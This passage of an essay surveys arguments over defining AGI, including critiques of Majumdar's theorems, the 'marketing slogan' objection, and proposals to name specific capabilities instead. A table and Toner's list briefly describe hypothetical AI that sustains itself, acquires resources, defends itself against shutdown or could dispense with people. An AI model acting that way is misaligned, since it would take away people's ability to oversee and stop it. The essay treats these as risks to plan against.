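They are right that Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, since an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. But their own standard is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "general". A doctor who treats a wide range of complaints is a general practitioner even if she can't do brain surgery. The paper acknowledges that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is roughly what most researchers mean by general intelligence.

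The more practical disagreement is about what to build. LeCun and his co-authors argue that, with limited resources, a system that only folds proteins should fold them better than one that also folds laundry. Yet their proposed replacement for AGI is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. That is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, and they don't define "useful".

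### General relative to what?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar defines AGI mathematically, relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that weights the tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. To qualify, a system must meet nine conditions. It must succeed at most of the tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier ones, handle combinations of them and withstand small changes to them. It must also pursue high-level goals, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

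One of these conditions requires that access to tools raise a system's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a system that already averages 0.95 without tools cannot qualify as an AGI, because its score can rise by at most 0.05.

Majumdar first proves that a system can count as an AGI under one distribution and not under another. He takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and puts all the weight on one and then on the other. This shows that the weights can matter, but a distribution with only one task is a poor test of generality. A particular system might still count as an AGI under every sensible distribution, or under none.

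His next result concerns small changes to the distribution of tasks. Suppose an AGI may fail at most 5% of tasks. If someone moves 6% of the weight to a task the system always fails, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his proof needs a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that fails 2% of tasks, for example, would still meet the 5% limit after any shift of up to three percentage points.

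His theorem about robustness has a similar problem. According to the theorem, a system fails the condition if some permitted change to the tasks harms its performance on any share of them, however small. That follows only if the standard tolerates no failures. If it tolerates 5%, a system still passes when rewording the tasks harms its performance on 1% of them.

Another theorem limits how far a system's average score on practice tasks can be expected to differ from its average on the whole distribution:

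expected difference ≤ √(2I ÷ n)

Here n is the number of practice tasks, and I measures how much information the trained system carries about those particular tasks. If n is 400 and I is 2, the expected difference is at most 0.1. A smaller I lowers this limit, which makes results on practice tasks more reliable evidence of broad ability. Majumdar infers the opposite, that these results are unreliable when I is small.

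He also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any weighting is its score on its worst task. He concludes that any definition based on a pass mark for average performance needs a distribution. But a system that reaches the pass mark on every task would pass under every weighting. *A Definition of AGI* requires 100%, so it doesn't depend on the weights, though its authors still had to choose the list.

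Majumdar's last main result relies on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no program can correctly determine in every case whether another program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He concludes that no procedure can certify AGI without error, including one that an AI runs on itself. He also calls plans for repeated self-improvement "ill-posed" if they depend on such a certificate.

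This argument has a gap, because Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. A tester can run a time-limited agent on a task and see what happens. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that judges every possible agent correctly. Testers usually want to know about one agent on one distribution of tasks. If the agent passes 300 tasks drawn at random from that distribution, they can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such tasks. An AI could also improve itself by keeping whatever changes raised its test results, without proving that it was an AGI.

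Majumdar's basic point still holds despite these problems. Claiming that a system is general without saying which tasks it can do is like claiming that a bridge is strong enough without saying what will cross it. But engineers respond by specifying the load rather than concluding that bridges have no strength.

### Who benefits from the term?

Hanna and Bender object mainly to how powerful people use the term, which Gopnik calls "a very good marketing slogan". They argue that talk of AGI promises something awesome without referring to any particular technology, which helps technology executives attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation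 of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

This criticism is persuasive because nobody can show that a vague enough promise has failed. Jensen Huang, for example, did not define AGI when he claimed in September 2026 that it had arrived. However, a word can be good marketing and still mean something. "Organic" helps sell vegetables, and many countries define it in law. Schmidt's argument would be poor even if everyone agreed on what AGI was, because it relies on a future invention to excuse present emissions.

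In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors deliberately offer no definition of AGI. They argue that AI researchers should not make it their guiding goal, because doing so worsens six problems:

- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- *Supercharging bad science*: vague goals lead to badly designed experiments and claims that nobody can refute.
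- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical.
- *Goal lottery*: money, fashion or luck determines which goals researchers adopt.
- *Generality debt*: researchers put off difficult decisions about what a tool is for by calling it general.
- *Normalized exclusion*: experts in other fields, and the people whom AI affects, have little say in its goals.

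Blili-Hamelin and co-authors recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They admit that researchers might instead be able to keep AGI as a goal and define it better. A precise definition would help with the first two problems but less with the others, since a company could write a clear definition that ignored what nurses and patients need.

If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest the "support and benefit of human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and people who disagree on almost every question about AI could endorse it. They rely on examples and earlier criticism and don't compare research groups that pursue AGI with groups that don't, so the harm they describe is plausible but hard to measure.

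### Clear from a distance

Marcus disagrees that nobody knows what AGI means, and wrote in early 2025 that its definition had been "reasonably clear" for a long time. His 2023 definition requires a machine's intelligence to be general, flexible, and at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel approved his wording at the time, and Peter Voss, who Marcus thinks probably coined the term independently, was also happy with it.

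Their agreement is good evidence of what the people who introduced the term meant by it. It doesn't provide a test, because someone still has to decide how reliable people are and at which tasks. Later in 2025 Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which calls the term "frustratingly nebulous". The two statements are compatible if the term has a clear central idea but an unclear boundary.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why the boundary has come to matter more by describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, every AI system was so far from the cloud that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. If AI had then improved evenly, as a child does while growing up, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities have developed very unevenly, so the best systems now meet some definitions and fall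 well short of others. Toner concludes that it is time to stop using the term.

Irving similarly compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. A traveller in London can sensibly say that she is flying there, although people who live nearby may disagree about which towns belong to it. The growing argument over AGI therefore doesn't show that the idea was always empty, because people would argue in the same way if they had reached the edge of something real.

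The comparison is fair, but it supports the term's past usefulness more than its present usefulness, because a traveller who has already reached the Bay Area needs a street address. It also doesn't show that AI has arrived, since people argue about the boundaries of empty ideas too.

### Naming the capability instead

A specific capability is the closest equivalent to an address. *A Definition of AGI* lists AGI among seven types of AI, some of which could arrive before AGI and others after. The last column gives examples of decisions that each type might affect.

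| Type | What it can do | A decision it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Who may use a model for biology |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | When to strengthen power grids |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself | How to keep the ability to shut systems down |
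| AGI | Match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Which general abilities to research next |
| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to create much better AI, without human input | How closely to supervise AI research |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all cognitive areas | Whether to permit its development |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people | How to support people without wages |

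Toner suggests a similar approach. Her list also includes AI research done without people and AI that can sustain itself, and it adds AI that deserves moral consideration. She gives a consequence for each. For instance, fully automated AI research could lead to very rapid progress, and AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy or chips could dispense with people.

These capabilities have unclear boundaries too. If an AI designs and trains its successor but a manager approves the electricity spending, people could dispute whether the AI worked "without human input". But such disputes are narrower than disputes about general intelligence, and it is easier to tell who could settle them. For example, biologists can assess whether a model helps people make pathogens without first agreeing on a theory of the mind.

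Naming the capability matters most for rules about danger. An AI that could disable a power grid might score well below 100% on the AGI checklist because it had no long-term memory and poor vision. A law that applied only to AGI would not cover it. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that a company's announcement of AGI would be "not an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers, whatever definition it used. That is too strong as a general claim, since such an announcement could once have affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, though only because of a contract.

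Vague concepts can still lead to workable rules. Adulthood has no natural starting point, so legislators choose an age, often a different one for driving than for voting. They could treat AGI the same way, with one threshold for a safety inspection and another for unemployment support. But the law would then depend on the thresholds and would hardly need the term "AGI".

The definition of AGI matters more to a forecast when the event is closer. Suppose an AI could meet the easiest definition ten years before the hardest. Someone who expects the easiest to be met in 50 years can leave the term undefined and still help a government think about pensions. If she expects it in two years, the ten-year gap is five times as long as the wait, and her forecast means little until she specifies the event. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* adds that some popular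 milestones are too late to be useful, because by the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, the events that most needed attention will already have happened.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd treats definitions as ways to pick out important concepts, so he is happy for people to call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if that helps them make a point. But he thinks current systems clearly don't meet one particular standard, which is that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Employers can check that standard against their own vacancies, whatever they call a system that meets it.
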